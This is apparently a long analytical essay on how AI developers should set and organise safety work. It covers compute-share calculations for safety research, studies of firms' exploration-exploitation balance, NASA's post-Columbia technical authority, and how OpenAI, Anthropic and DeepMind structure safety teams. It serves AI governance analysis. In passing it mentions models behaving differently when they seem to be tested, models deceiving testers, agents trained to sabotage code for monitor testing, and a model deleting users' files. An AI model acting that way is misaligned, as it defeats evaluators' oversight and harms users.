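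Suppose the starting risk is only 5 percent and losing control of AI would kill everyone. Gan's constant safety share of 14.77 percent then cuts the risk to 3.1 percent, or by about 0.16 points for each 1 percent of lost service. At Jones's value of life, a 0.16-point reduction is worth over $5 trillion to Americans. If the developer earned $100 billion from customers over the period, 1 percent of its service would be worth about $1 billion. Safety compute could therefore be thousands of times less effective than Gan assumes and still be worth buying from the public's point of view. For a $1 trillion company that considers only its own destruction, the same reduction is worth about $1.6 billion, which justifies raising the safety share above 5 percent, but not by very much.

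### Which assumptions drive the answer

The table shows how the 63.5 percent break-even point moves when one assumption changes. Capability research is the cheaper source whenever the break-even point is above the most that customers could use, which is 95 percent in most rows.

| Change to the baseline | Break-even point | Cheaper source of safety compute |
|---|---:|---|
| None | 63.5% | Depends on who can use the released chips |
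| Capability research has 65 percent of compute | 97.4% | Capability research |
| Capability research has 35 percent of compute | 46.6% | Customers |
| Capability progress responds less to compute (exponent 0.3) | 98.2% | Capability research |
| Capability progress rises in proportion to compute | 41.1% | Customers |
| Extra service loses its value faster (exponent 0.25) | 239.9% | Capability research |
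| Extra service loses its value more slowly (exponent 0.75) | 42.9% | Customers |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% | Customers |

The most important assumption is how quickly extra service loses its value. Gan chose the baseline square root without estimating it. Available estimates of demand for AI services cover only the short run, but they suggest that the value falls much faster, which favours taking compute from capability research. Customers who have already lost a lot of compute also value what they have left more highly. Once they are giving up more than about 30 percent of their service, any further increase in safety's share sacrifices less value when the compute comes from capability research, even if customers could use every released chip.

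Other changes affect the risk far more than they affect who should pay. The baseline assumes the danger ends with the takeoff period. If the danger continued at full strength afterwards and faded only as safety knowledge grew, the probability of catastrophe would be 99.98 percent at full speed and 99.25 percent with a constant safety share of 14.5 percent. The same spending would reduce the risk very little. The model also covers only one developer and represents a rival only through the 12-month limit on delay.

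### When safety work also advances capability

Gan tests a version in which a chip used for safety advances capability a fifth as much as one used for capability research, and Lifland and colleagues assume the same ratio. At that ratio, a developer that moves 20 percentage points of its compute from capability research to safety gives up the equivalent of only 16 points of capability research.

With a constant safety share of 14.5 percent, this spillover raises the probability of catastrophe only from 58.1 to 58.7 percent. It has a much larger effect on how much service customers lose to that share, because better models reach them sooner. A regulator who knew about the spillover would therefore devote more effort to safety and could lower the probability of catastrophe to about 53 percent. Committing to a share without knowing about it leaves the probability more than 5 points higher. By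 contrast, if there is no spillover, not knowing how productive safety research is raises the probability by at most 0.28 points, largely because customers can bear the same shares either way.

Gan counts faster capability progress as a benefit, but a developer that fears it is already moving too fast should count it as a harm. Either way, the developer needs to estimate how much each kind of safety work advances capability before it sets a share for safety. It can start with the projects it logs as mixed work.

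### When people or ideas run short

Gan's model has no talent limit, so compute produces knowledge at the same rate whether the safety team has ten people or a thousand. The nearest test of such a limit weakens the returns to safety compute by replacing the square root with an exponent of 0.2. Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent then increases learning by 7 percent instead of 21, and raising it to 25 percent increases learning by 19 percent instead of 62. The break-even point rises to 95 percent, so taking chips from capability research becomes about as good as taking them from customers, even if every released chip could be used. Slowing capability research gives the existing researchers more time, which helps even when extra chips do little.

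If each safety researcher can use only a fixed number of chips, compute beyond that limit adds nothing, and the developer should apply the marginal rule to hiring instead. Suppose another $10 million of chips would speed up safety research by 1 percent and another $10 million of staff would speed it up by 3 percent. The developer should then hire until the two returns are equal. If it can't find anyone good enough to hire, delaying capability research may be the only way to get more work from the people it has.

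Gan also assumes that useful ideas never get harder to find. At a 5 percent share, the danger halves every eight months for as long as research continues. If the easy ideas come first, each halving would take longer than the one before, and a developer that spent heavily at the start would reach the hard problems sooner. Lessons learned on today's models may also fail on stronger ones. In a variant where early knowledge loses half its protective effect by the end of the takeoff period, the 14.5 percent share leaves a 77 percent probability of catastrophe instead of 58 percent. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as assumed, the probability falls only from 97.9 percent at the reference split to 96.8 percent. If it is less than about a sixth as productive, taking compute from capability research reduces danger less than taking it from customers, because the extra months of exposure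 add more danger than the researchers' findings remove.

### Running the calculation on a developer's own figures

A developer can use Gan's method and replace most of Gan's numbers with figures from its own records and a few explicit guesses.

1. Measure how much compute goes to customers, capability research, safety research and safeguard operations over at least a full quarter, rather than the single week behind Anthropic's 6 percent.
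2. Estimate what more safety compute would achieve. The developer could double the compute of a few safety teams for a quarter and have outside researchers judge the results without knowing which teams had more. If output rises by about 21 percent, Gan's function is a reasonable fit. If it rises by about 7 percent, returns are much weaker, and the developer should check whether those teams need more people.
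3. Write down the chance of serious harm over the next year or so, and how much of it safety research could remove. Several people should do this separately, including some from outside the company, and the developer should keep the range of answers.
4. Put a value on the harm, once for the company alone and once for everyone affected.
5. Price a percentage point of compute from each source. For customers, the price is the profit lost on the least valuable work they would give up. For capability research, it is the cost of the delay. If finishing takes *T* months at the current split, research capacity doubles every *d* months, and a cut reduces the pace to a fraction *m*, the new time is *d* × log₂(1 + (2^(*T*/*d*) − 1)/*m*).
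6. Raise the safety share one point at a time, using the cheaper source, until the next point avoids less harm than it costs.
7. Repeat the calculation with the pessimistic and optimistic guesses, and again whenever a new model changes the risk.

A hypothetical developer gives safety 5 percent of its compute. At the end of the year, it faces a 2 percent chance of a disaster that would do $2 trillion of damage. Each extra percentage point of compute given to safety would cost it $1 billion in lost profit. Its safety research works as in Gan's baseline.

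| Safety share | Chance of disaster | Harm avoided by the next point | Cost of the next point |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 2.00% | $1.9 billion | $1 billion |
| 10% | 1.61% | $1.1 billion | $1 billion |
| 12% | 1.51% | $0.97 billion | $1 billion |
| 20% | 1.19% | $0.60 billion | $1 billion |

The developer should stop at 12 percent. If it counted only $1 trillion of the damage, it would stay at 5 percent, and if it counted $5 trillion, it would raise its share to 30 percent. With the weaker returns from the second step, even the first extra percentage point would avoid only about $0.8 billion of harm, so at $2 trillion of damage the developer would keep its share at 5 percent and consider hiring instead.

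## What studies of firms say about the right balance

March's simulations showed how exploitation can crowd out exploration, but not how much this harms real companies' performance. Management researchers have since compared how much firms explore with how well they perform. Most of these studies find that firms perform better when they both explore and exploit, but the measured benefit ranges from large to barely detectable. None of them gives a percentage that an AI developer could adopt.

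### Scoring the two activities separately

He and Wong (2004), in *Exploration vs. Exploitation*, surveyed 206 manufacturing firms about their approach to innovation to test for ambidexterity, an organisation's ability to explore and exploit at the same time. They gave each firm a score for exploration and another for exploitation, then multiplied the two scores and also measured the gap between them. Sales tended to grow faster where the multiplied score was higher, and more slowly where the gap was wider.

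These scores are of little help in deciding how to divide a budget, since a firm can score 7 on both. Kerry and DeSimone (2019), in *Learning Organizational Ambidexterity*, also criticise the gap measure for ignoring the difference between exploration and exploitation. A gap of 6 could mean far too much exploration or far too little.

### The S&P 500 study

*Exploration, Exploitation, and Financial Performance* (Uotila, Maula and colleagues, 2009) measured exploration as a share because firms trade it off against exploitation, much as a developer must trade off uses of a fixed pool of compute. The study followed 279 manufacturing and information technology firms from the 1989 S&P 500 index until 2004. A program searched 258,513 Reuters news items for words from March's definitions, such as "experiment" and "discover" for exploration and "refine" and the stem "efficien" for exploitation. A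 firm's score for each year was its number of exploration words divided by its total for both kinds.

They compared the scores with Tobin's Q, the market value of a firm's assets divided by their value in its accounts. Share prices reflect what investors expect in later years, so this measure can credit exploration before it earns any money. In an industry with average research spending, the estimated effect of a score *x* on Tobin's Q is

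0.321*x* − 0.221*x*²

This is an inverted U that peaks at 0.321 / (2 × 0.221), or about 0.73. The table shows how much value a firm with $10 billion in book assets loses in the first year by being away from the peak.

| Exploration score | Shortfall in Tobin's Q | Market value lost |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.117 | $1.17 billion |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | $610 million |
| 0.5 | 0.011 | $110 million |
| 0.73 | 0 | $0 |
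| 1 | 0.017 | $170 million |

Around 80 percent of the firms explored less than the estimated optimum. The effect was negligible in industries that spent little on research but large in those that spent a lot.

Uotila and colleagues conclude that the best balance depends on a firm's environment, but their coefficients put the best share at about 0.73 in all industries with average or higher research spending. The curve around that peak gets steeper as research spending rises, so firms in fast-moving industries lose more by missing the best share. The study doesn't show that their best share is higher.

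### Whether the curve turns down

The evidence that a firm can explore too much is weak. The squared term, which bends the curve, is significant only at the 10 percent level. The estimated slope is −0.121 at a score of 1, where the curve should be falling fastest, but the published standard errors imply a standard error of at least 0.134 for that estimate. In an average industry, the true curve could easily be flat or still rising at that point.

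*Thinking about U* (Haans, Pieters and He, 2016) reviewed 110 articles about curved relationships in the journal that published the S&P 500 study. (Its third author also wrote the 2004 study with Wong.) The review found incorrect tests and weak causal arguments, and researchers often confused a curve whose peak moves with one that only gets steeper. It recommends a three-step test, which requires a significant squared term, a curve that clearly rises at one end of the data and falls at the other, and a peak well inside the data. By 2020, Haans saw many researchers using the test but few checking whether another shape fitted better.

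Other shapes can easily pass for an inverted U. Suppose performance rises steadily until exploration reaches half of the total, then stays level. A quadratic curve fitted to evenly spread data from such firms will peak at an exploration share of about 0.77 and then turn down, although no firm did worse by exploring more. In *Inflection Points, Kinks, and Jumps*, Arin, Minniti and colleagues criticise management researchers for choosing a shape in advance, and recommend looking for the turning points in the data first.

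If the true curve levels off, the 80 percent figure is probably too high, because some firms below the estimated peak would already be on the flat part. The firms with the lowest scores would still be exploring too little, since that conclusion depends on the rising side of the curve, for which the evidence is better.

### News, surveys and patents

A score of 0.73 describes the wording of a company's news coverage, not the share of its budget spent on exploration. To check their word list, Uotila and colleagues had people classify the business moves reported in 1,055 articles about 14 companies. Articles about exploration used 4.5 exploration words and 1.6 exploitation words per 1,000 words. Articles about exploitation used 1.5 exploration words and 3.0 exploitation words. A company that appeared only in the first kind of article would score about 0.74, and one that appeared only in the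 second kind would score 0.33. At those rates, a company would reach the supposed optimum of 0.73 only if about 96 percent of its coverage was about exploration. That share is implausible as budget advice, and it suggests that the scale means something different in the larger set of news.

The word count also agreed only loosely with the human classification. The correlation was 0.52, and with only 14 companies the true figure could be anywhere from about zero to 0.8. Some words are poor guides to exploration. The researchers excluded "PlayStation" and "Internet Explorer", but still counted a report that two chip makers would pool designs to reduce "risks and costs" towards exploration. By the same rule, a news story about the risks of an AI model would make its developer look more exploratory. Dropping any single word from the list did not materially change the results.

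Surveys can cover work that never reaches the news, but they depend on managers' opinions. A manager who thinks the company is doing well may rate both its innovation and its results generously, which creates a correlation even if exploration had no effect on results. Researchers can avoid this by measuring performance from company accounts.

Patents are a record that managers can't revise afterwards. A researcher might count a firm as exploring when it patents in a field that is new to it, or when its patents draw on unfamiliar earlier work. But patent counts leave out failed projects and anything a company keeps secret or publishes instead of patenting. They would be a particularly poor measure of AI safety research, much of which produces papers, tests and internal tools.

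### Combining the studies

*Organizational ambidexterity and performance* (Junni and colleagues, 2013), a meta-analysis combining the results of many studies, found that the benefit of ambidexterity depended heavily on the setting and the research method. The benefit was stronger outside manufacturing. It was also stronger in studies that relied on people's perceptions of performance or measured everything at one time, both of which make bias more likely.

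According to Kerry and DeSimone, the average correlation in that meta-analysis was only 0.06 after statistical corrections. With a correlation of that size, about 52 of every 100 firms with above-average ambidexterity would perform above average, compared with 48 of every 100 firms with below-average ambidexterity. Kerry and DeSimone call the evidence "underwhelming", but Luger, Raisch and Schimmer (2018), in *Dynamic Balancing of Exploration and Exploitation*, cite the same meta-analysis as strong evidence of a benefit. Both descriptions are defensible if Kerry and DeSimone mean the size of the average effect and Luger and colleagues mean confidence that some effect exists. The size of the effect matters more to someone setting a budget.

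Kerry and DeSimone think the usual methods understate the effect. They combined 50 studies and found that the overlap between exploration and exploitation explained more of the variation in performance than either did alone. They take this to mean that the two activities reinforce each other. That may be right, but good management could also produce this overlap by improving both.

Later meta-analyses have made a single best balance look less likely:

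- *A meta-analytic study on exploration and exploitation* (2019) combined 143 studies and found that firms that explore more also tend to exploit more. This does not remove the trade-off within a fixed budget, because a richer firm can spend more on both.
- Wenke, Zapkau and Schwens (2021), in *Too Small to do it All?*, combined 34 studies covering 5,488 small and medium-sized firms. Ambidexterity was less positively related to performance than exploration or exploitation alone. The researchers suggest studying whether small firms should alternate between the two, which could also be a sensible plan for a developer with few staff and chips.
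- Marín-Idárraga, Hurtado González and Cabello Medina (2022), in *Factors affecting the effect of exploitation and exploration on performance*, combined 102 studies and found that the effects depended on conditions such as spare resources, competition and how fast the environment changed.
- Marin Idarraga, Hurtado González and colleagues (2025), in *Ambidexterity and innovation*, combined 330 studies and questioned whether any of these activities affects performance directly. Exploration and exploitation seemed to help by producing innovation, but the researchers did not find the same route for ambidexterity.

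More studies don't necessarily make the average more accurate. Morris (2023) warns that meta-analyses often rely on a skewed sample of findings and on corrections based on unproven assumptions about the data. If journals mostly publish studies that found a benefit, combining hundreds of them repeats the bias.

### Reverse causation and missing firms

A successful firm can fund more exploration, so good performance may cause exploration. A survey taken at one time can't show whether this is happening or exploration is improving performance. Uotila and colleagues did better by following firms for years, accounting for each firm's previous Tobin's Q, and using earlier data to separate cause from effect. However, their main check on this method returned a perfect 1.00, which usually means the model contains too many variables for the check to detect a problem. They got similar results with fewer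 variables, which is somewhat reassuring.

Survivor bias arises when failed firms drop out of the data. Suppose ten firms explore heavily, and four go bankrupt while six grow by 20 percent. Another ten firms explore little, and all grow by 5 percent. A survey of the surviving firms would suggest that heavy exploration quadruples growth. But if each bankruptcy counts as a loss of 100 percent, the heavy explorers lost 28 percent on average. The bias can also make exploration look less useful than it is, if the firms that disappeared had explored too little and become obsolete.

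Uotila and colleagues chose their firms from the 1989 index, which helps because an old list includes companies that later failed. However, every company on it was already a success by then. The analysis has 2,754 yearly observations out of about 4,200 possible for its 279 firms. Mergers, failures and gaps in the data probably account for much of the difference.

### Using an inverted U to choose a share

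If the relationship is an inverted U, the best share lies between the two extremes, and a firm gains most by moving away from one of them. In the S&P 500 estimates, a firm with $10 billion of assets gains about $500 million by raising its score from 0.2 to 0.5, but only another $110 million by going from 0.5 to the peak. A developer far below a reasonable safety share should therefore start increasing it before working out the exact best figure.

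The best share can also change over time. Luger and colleagues applied the word-count method to 34,853 press releases issued between 1999 and 2014 by insurance companies, which they drew from a 1999 index to limit survivor bias. Firms that had balanced exploration and exploitation tended to keep that balance. This hurt their performance from 1999 to 2005 but helped it from 2006 to 2014, when conditions changed gradually.

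The earlier period included the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and Hurricane Katrina. Before the attacks, insurers did not consider terrorism a major risk or exclude it from their policies. Afterwards they had to build new risk models, and the balance that had suited their old business no longer worked. This evidence comes from one industry, and the division between the two periods is debatable because the supposedly gradual one includes the 2008 financial crisis. Still, a developer whose AI models have just acquired a dangerous new ability is in a similar position to those insurers and should not assume that last year's safety share is still right.

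Copying another firm's share is risky for the same reason. Two developers may both give safety 6 percent of their research compute, but a developer that already has reliable monitors needs a different amount of new safety research from one that has just started using autonomous agents.

### Company value and public safety

All these studies measure how a balance affects the firm, usually through sales, profit or market value. Tobin's Q reflects harm to outsiders only as far as investors expect the company to pay compensation, lose customers or face new rules, so the share that maximises market value could be far too low for the public. It may also differ from the share that best helps the company survive. Kerry and DeSimone cite stock-market research in which the longest-surviving companies typically performed below the market average at any given time.

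The finding that most large firms explore too little doesn't directly show that AI developers spend too little on safety, because capability research also counts as exploration.

The S&P 500 study does offer some evidence about how managers treat work with distant and uncertain benefits. The firms appear to have explored too little even to maximize their own market value, though they would have kept much of the gain from exploring more. Managers have even less reason to correct this error in safety research, where much of the gain goes to outsiders. When a developer's calculations produce a range of reasonable safety shares, this is a modest reason to choose one from the upper half.

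## Choosing between a separate safety team and safety staff inside other teams

A developer that has chosen a safety share still has to decide where its safety staff will work. It can put them in a separate team with its own leader, goals and budget, which management researchers call structural separation. Or it can embed them in other teams, so that, for example, a researcher who studies deception works in the group that trains the next model and reports to that group's manager. A hybrid has a central safety team and also places some safety staff in other teams.

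A safety researcher embedded in the training group might learn that the group has changed how it rewards the model and start testing the change within two days. A researcher in a separate safety team might not hear about it until the model is nearly finished. But if the training run crashes, the embedded researcher will probably spend the next week helping to fix it, while the separate researcher continues with their safety project.

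*Contextual Determinants of Organizational Ambidexterity* (Gibson and Birkinshaw, 2002) describes much the same trade-off in ordinary companies. Separate units ensure attention to both the current business and the new one, but they duplicate effort, coordinate poorly and can demoralise the people who work only on the current business. When one unit does both jobs, the two kinds of work stay more closely connected, but people are less sure of their roles, and work on the current business typically crowds out work on the new one.

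### Four ways to run a breakthrough project

In *The Ambidextrous Organization* (2004), O'Reilly and Tushman compared the results of different organizational designs across 35 attempts to launch a breakthrough product or service, made by 15 business units in nine industries.

| Design | Where the project sat | Projects | Reached their goals |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Functional | Inside the existing departments | 7 | 25% |
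| Cross-functional team | Inside the company, outside the usual chain of command | 9 | None |
| Unsupported team | Outside both the company's structure and its chain of command | 4 | None |
| Ambidextrous | A separate unit tied into senior management | 15 | Over 90% |

(The functional projects probably had two successes, since a quarter of seven isn't a whole number.) The existing business also held steady or improved in almost every case under the ambidextrous design, and it often declined under the others. The exception was a breakthrough meant to replace one of the company's existing products, where the functional design did as well as the ambidextrous one.

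The gap is very large, but the sample is small. If each unsupported team had an even chance of success, all four would still fail about one time in sixteen. Companies also chose their own designs, and a company that can hold a senior team together may be better at launching products anyway. O'Reilly and Tushman partly address this by looking at projects that changed design. Seven of the eight projects that moved to the ambidextrous design improved substantially, and two of the three that moved away from it got substantially worse. But managers tend to reorganise projects that are doing badly, so some of the seven that improved might have recovered without the change.

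USA Today tried full separation before adopting the ambidextrous design. In 1995 it set up an online news service on a different floor, hired outsiders to work on it, and let them operate independently. The service made a small profit but grew slowly. The newspaper's executives saw it as a competitor and shared little with it, so it ran short of cash and began losing good staff. Its head wanted to spin it off. Tom Curley, the publisher, instead kept the online staff separate but had the heads of the print, online and television units meet every day to share stories and assignments. He also replaced the online unit's head, tied executives' bonuses to growth across all three units, and dismissed 40 percent of his executive team.

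The head of the online service had been on Curley's executive team all along, but that didn't protect the unit when the other executives had no reason to help it. OpenAI's Superalignment team may have had a similar problem, since it reportedly ran short of compute even though the company's chief scientist co-led it. A developer that sets up a separate safety team should therefore check both whom its leader reports to and whether the managers who control chips and model access have agreed to support it.

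Ciba Vision, a contact lens maker, made such support easier to get by putting one person in charge of the trade-offs. It created separate units for its breakthrough projects, each with its own research, finance and marketing staff. The project leaders sat in on the president's executive meetings and all reported to the vice president of research, who knew the existing business well. An AI developer could copy this by having the heads of several safety groups report to one executive whom the training teams already trust.

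### Letting people divide their own time

Gibson and Birkinshaw preferred a design in which individuals balance the two kinds of work themselves. They thought it would last longer because the whole organisation adapts, rather than one special unit. *Building Ambidexterity Into an Organization*, their 2004 MIT Sloan Management Review article for managers, gives the example of an operations manager in France at a coffee and tea distributor. He ran his plant four days a week and spent the fifth developing a device that reported faults in vending machines. Managers in several other countries later adopted the device.

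To test the idea, Gibson and Birkinshaw surveyed 4,234 people in 41 business units of ten multinational companies. They asked whether each unit's management systems worked towards the same goals (alignment) and let the unit respond quickly to change (adaptability). They sorted the units into four groups and compared managers' ratings of performance on a seven-point scale. The seven units that were mainly aligned averaged 3.21, and the eleven that were mainly adaptable averaged 3.74. Eighteen units with middling scores on both averaged 4.10, and five with high scores on both averaged 4.60.

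Because the same managers had rated everything, Gibson and Birkinshaw repeated the comparison using junior employees' ratings of alignment and adaptability. The groups ranked in the same order, but the top two nearly tied, at 4.13 and 4.11. The published version, *The Antecedents, Consequences, and Mediating Role of Organizational Ambidexterity* (2004), covers 4,195 people in 41 units and also supports the hypotheses.

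Neither version shows that letting people divide their own time works better than separation. The survey measured how aligned and adaptable a unit was, and a unit could be both without letting individuals divide their own time. Gibson and Birkinshaw link this combination to a workplace with demanding goals, accountability, support from managers and trust. They also consider the two designs complementary, and name Hewlett-Packard, 3M and Intel as companies that use both.

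Unlike much safety work, the French manager's spare-day project also helped his own customers, and he could see whether it worked. A researcher who spends every Friday studying how a future model might deceive its testers has no such results to show the head of a product team. If the product head decides the researcher's pay, the researcher will probably end up doing product work on Fridays. Self-directed time seems better suited to safety work that helps the host team soon, such as finding out why a model keeps deleting users' files.

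### Which links make separation work

Separate units seem to do better when they have good links to the rest of the company. *Structural Differentiation and Ambidexterity* (Jansen, Tempelaar and colleagues, 2009) surveyed the directors of 230 firms in 2005 about how their firms separated and connected units. A year later it asked the same directors how much exploratory and exploitative innovation their firms did, and added the two scores to measure ambidexterity.

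A firm with one standard deviation more separation than average scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on ambidexterity. Once Jansen and colleagues accounted for four kinds of link between units, the figure fell to 0.11, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. A senior team whose members got on well and worked closely together seemed to explain part of the effect, as did formal connections lower in the firm, such as liaison staff and joint project teams.

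Jansen and colleagues conclude that separation helps through these links, which is plausible but a little stronger than their figures support. Multiplying their coefficients gives about 0.05 for the formal connections and 0.03 for the senior team, together roughly a third of the original 0.23. About half of the effect remains unexplained, and 230 firms may have been too few to detect this remainder. The same director also answered both surveys for each firm.

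Shared bonuses for senior managers made no detectable difference, although O'Reilly and Tushman had said they helped at USA Today and Ciba Vision. AI developers also have reason to be wary of them, because a bonus that depends on the company's growth rewards the head of safety for letting releases go ahead. A liaison in each training group is probably a better first step, especially if the liaison can tell safety researchers about changes before they happen.

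### Why a few links can beat many

A company can also have too much contact between teams. Fang, Lee and Schilling (2006), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks*, simulated an organisation divided into small groups. They adapted March's model of how employees learn, but had people learn directly from one another instead of from an official view. It works like this:

1. The world consists of 100 facts. Each person starts with a random belief about each one, which may be right, wrong or no opinion.
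2. The facts come in blocks of five. A person gets five points for having a whole block right and nothing for having four out of five, so the highest possible score is 100.
3. People work in groups of seven, and each has six contacts. The researchers replace some of these contacts with people chosen at random from the rest of the organisation.
4. In every round, each person looks at the contacts who have higher scores and finds the majority belief among them on each fact. The person then adopts that belief with a 30 percent chance.
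5. The rounds continue until nobody changes their mind.

The organisation learned most when about a tenth of the contacts were random, or roughly four outside contacts in total for each group of seven. The average score was only about 37 when everyone was in contact with everyone else, and close to zero when the groups had no contact with each other.

With full contact, people throughout the organisation copy the same early leaders. Someone who has solved a block that the leaders got wrong may give up the right answer before anyone else learns it. Nobody in the model invents new beliefs, so the organisation can't recover an answer once it disappears. Isolated groups keep their different ideas for longer, but each group soon runs out of better performers to copy.

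When groups have only a few outside contacts, each has time to develop its own answers first. Then one member sees a higher scorer in another group and copies some of that person's beliefs. Many of these mixtures are worse, since one wrong belief spoils a block. But occasionally a mixture combines blocks that the two groups had solved separately. The member who copied then has the highest score in their own group, and the others start copying that member.

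The published version, *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design* (2010), also finds that a moderate number of links between groups works best, and that this holds for problems of different difficulty, in changing environments and when staff come and go. The result still depends on people being able to see who is doing better. Safety researchers often can't, because a method for detecting deception may look excellent until someone tries it on a model that deceives well. Links between groups could then spread a popular mistake as easily as a good idea.

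All the groups in the simulation also work on the same problem, so its results are more useful for deciding how to divide a safety department than for deciding how far to separate safety researchers from capability researchers. A developer with 60 people working on deception might do better with several groups that try different approaches and occasionally compare results than with one large team that settles on a single method in its first month. The figure of a tenth comes from the model's rules and isn't a staffing ratio.

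### Separate units and alternating designs

Blindenbach-Driessen and van den Ende (2014), in *The locus of innovation*, added a question to a national survey of Dutch firms about whether a firm's innovation happened mostly in a dedicated unit or throughout the firm. Firms with a dedicated unit explored more and exploited more, in both manufacturing and services. This suggests that a separate unit need not hold back the rest of the business, although it could also mean that firms with money to spare are more likely to set one up.

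The advantage for exploration was smaller in service firms, and so was the financial return from combining the two activities. Blindenbach-Driessen and van den Ende warn that a dedicated unit is expensive and may not be enough by itself for a service firm. An AI developer builds a model over many months, rather like a manufacturer designing a new product, and then serves it to customers every day, as a service firm does. The safety work done during daily service probably gains least from a separate unit.

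A company can also change design over time. Boumgarden, Nickerson and Zenger (2012), in *Sailing into the wind*, compared ambidexterity with alternation, in which a firm favours exploration for a period and then exploitation. They re-examined well-known cases from both lines of research and concluded that alternation may give better long-run results, with ambidexterity adding some benefit within each period. *An empirical examination of vacillation theory* (2016) used patents to test alternation on a larger sample. Firms did worse if they switched too often or too rarely, or if their changes were too large or too small.

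Alternation is risky if the developer neglects safety in some years, because some harms can't be undone. It is safer to keep the amount of safety work steady and alternate where people do it. For example, researchers could spend nine months in a central team and then three with a training group, where they would apply their findings and learn how the newest model differs from the last.

### The Columbia board's technical authority

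Some safety staff need the power to stop a project, and the research on innovation doesn't cover this. The best-known case for giving them that power comes from spaceflight. In February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing seven astronauts, after a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. The official investigation, CAIB (2003), concluded that NASA had to change its culture as well as its hardware.

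According to Warwick, the investigators found that safety had been losing out to cost and schedule. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, said that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins". A shuttle manager who is behind schedule has a strong reason to judge a small departure from the rules acceptable, and an engineer under that manager has a strong reason to agree.

According to Spaceflight Now, the board recommended an independent technical authority that would maintain the shuttle's technical standards and have sole power to grant exceptions to them. It would decide what counted as an anomaly and check for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's schedule or costs.

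The board had a historical reason to care about who paid for safety work. In the early 1960s, NASA had an Office of Reliability and Quality Assurance, but the human spaceflight programme funded it, and CAIB notes that by 1963 it had disappeared from the organisation charts. For the next few years, contractors and project offices assessed their own risks in what CAIB calls a "loose federation". In January 1967, a fire during a ground test killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. This sequence shows how easily a programme can continue after losing the office it funds to check it, though it doesn't prove that the office would have prevented the fire.

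An AI developer could give similar powers to the group that tests models before release. The group would own the release standards, and a product team that wanted to launch a model that had failed a test would need its permission. It would also decide whether a strange result, such as a model that behaved differently when it seemed to know it was in a test, was a fault that needed investigation. Its money would come from the chief executive's or the board's budget rather than from the model programme. (How to protect such a budget is a separate problem.)

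NASA's engineers could write standards for many parts of the shuttle because they could measure when those parts failed. AI developers have far fewer tests of that quality, so a technical authority would often have to rely on judgment. It would still help if the people making those judgments had nothing to gain from an early release.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has moved towards placing safety staff inside other teams. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams. Sam Altman had announced the team in September 2024. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's chief futurist.

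Çıtak (2026), in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*, links the end of the Mission Alignment team to the closure of the Superalignment team and describes OpenAI as integrating safety and mission work across its research and product divisions. But the two teams had different jobs. According to Platformer, the Mission Alignment team existed to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Its end is therefore not evidence that OpenAI closed another technical alignment research group. The company also still does safety work elsewhere, including the monitoring of AI agents that it announced in August.

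A named safety team may not last long. Mission Alignment closed after about 16 months, and Superalignment, which had a four-year plan, closed in less than a year. Researchers who expect their team to last only 16 months have a good reason to avoid questions that take three years to answer.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described arrangements closer to a hybrid. In 2025, Anthropic had separate research teams for alignment, interpretability and testing dangerous abilities, while a Safeguards team dealt with misuse of deployed models. In 2024, Google DeepMind's researchers described an AGI Safety and Alignment team that covered both alignment research and tests for dangerous abilities. Both companies may have reorganised since then. Who sets the researchers' pay and whether the testers can delay a release matter more than how the teams are arranged, but team names don't show either.

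A separate alignment team can become isolated without its members noticing. It may spend a year on a method that works on last year's models but is too slow for the training group to use. If it gets the newest model only a week before release, its findings will usually come too late to change anything. The team is also easy to close, because a manager can do it with one announcement and move its members to teams with vacancies.

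Embedded staff don't face that kind of closure, but they can lose their time for safety work without losing their jobs. Suppose a developer places 20 safety researchers in ten model teams, and each team takes its two researchers off safety work for three weeks before each of four releases a year. Each researcher loses 12 of about 46 working weeks, so the developer still reports 20 safety researchers but gets the work of about 15. Safety research has fallen by a quarter without anyone deciding to cut it, and journalists are unlikely to report the change. They noticed the end of the Mission Alignment team partly because it had a name, a leader and a known purpose.

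A hybrid can reduce both risks if embedded researchers report to a manager in the central safety team. That manager should set their main goals and decide their pay, while the host team directs their daily work within agreed limits. The host team will sometimes resent having to include someone it can't fully direct. A developer can make the arrangement more attractive by having the embedded researchers spend some of their time on safety problems the host team wants solved.

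### Choosing by type of work

For most developers, some kinds of safety work belong in a separate team and some belong inside other teams. The choice depends partly on how much the work would suffer if someone borrowed its staff for a month, and on whether the staff must be able to refuse something their colleagues want.

Long-horizon research, including work on how to control models that don't exist yet, belongs in a separate team. It suffers most when its staff are borrowed for other work, and it usually needs the least daily contact with a product. The team needs early access to new models, a leader with allies among senior managers, and a liaison in each major training group. A large developer can run several such teams on the same problem. A developer with only five safety researchers probably can't, but it can put all five under one manager instead of scattering them. When a project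 seems ready to use, some of the researchers should join the training group for a few months to try it there.

Who should run a test depends on the decision it informs. The training group can run tests that help it choose between two versions of a model. Tests that decide whether the company may release a model, or let it work without supervision, should belong to a group that the model's programme neither manages nor funds. The evaluators in that group still need to spend time with the people who train the model. Otherwise, they may not know that the model has had extra training on tasks like those in their test, which would inflate the results. They can work beside the training group every day as long as they report to someone else and have the authority to withhold approval.

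Safeguard operations usually belong with the engineers who run the product or the AI agents. If a misuse filter breaks at midnight, someone who understands the live system must be on duty. In O'Reilly and Tushman's study, ordinary departments did as well as separate units on replacement products, and improving an existing filter is similar work. But the product team shouldn't decide how many attacks the filter may miss, because a stricter filter also blocks some paying customers. The evaluation group should set that limit, and turning the filter off should require its approval.

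A single project may need all of these arrangements in turn. For instance, a research team might invent a monitor for AI agents, evaluators might test it against agents they have trained to sabotage code, and the engineers who run the agents might install it. Two of the inventors could join those engineers for three months to fix problems that arise in daily use. The developer should keep their research posts open while they are away. Otherwise, it will have moved two people from research to operations without changing its safety headcount.

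## Ring-fencing the budget and stopping the leaks

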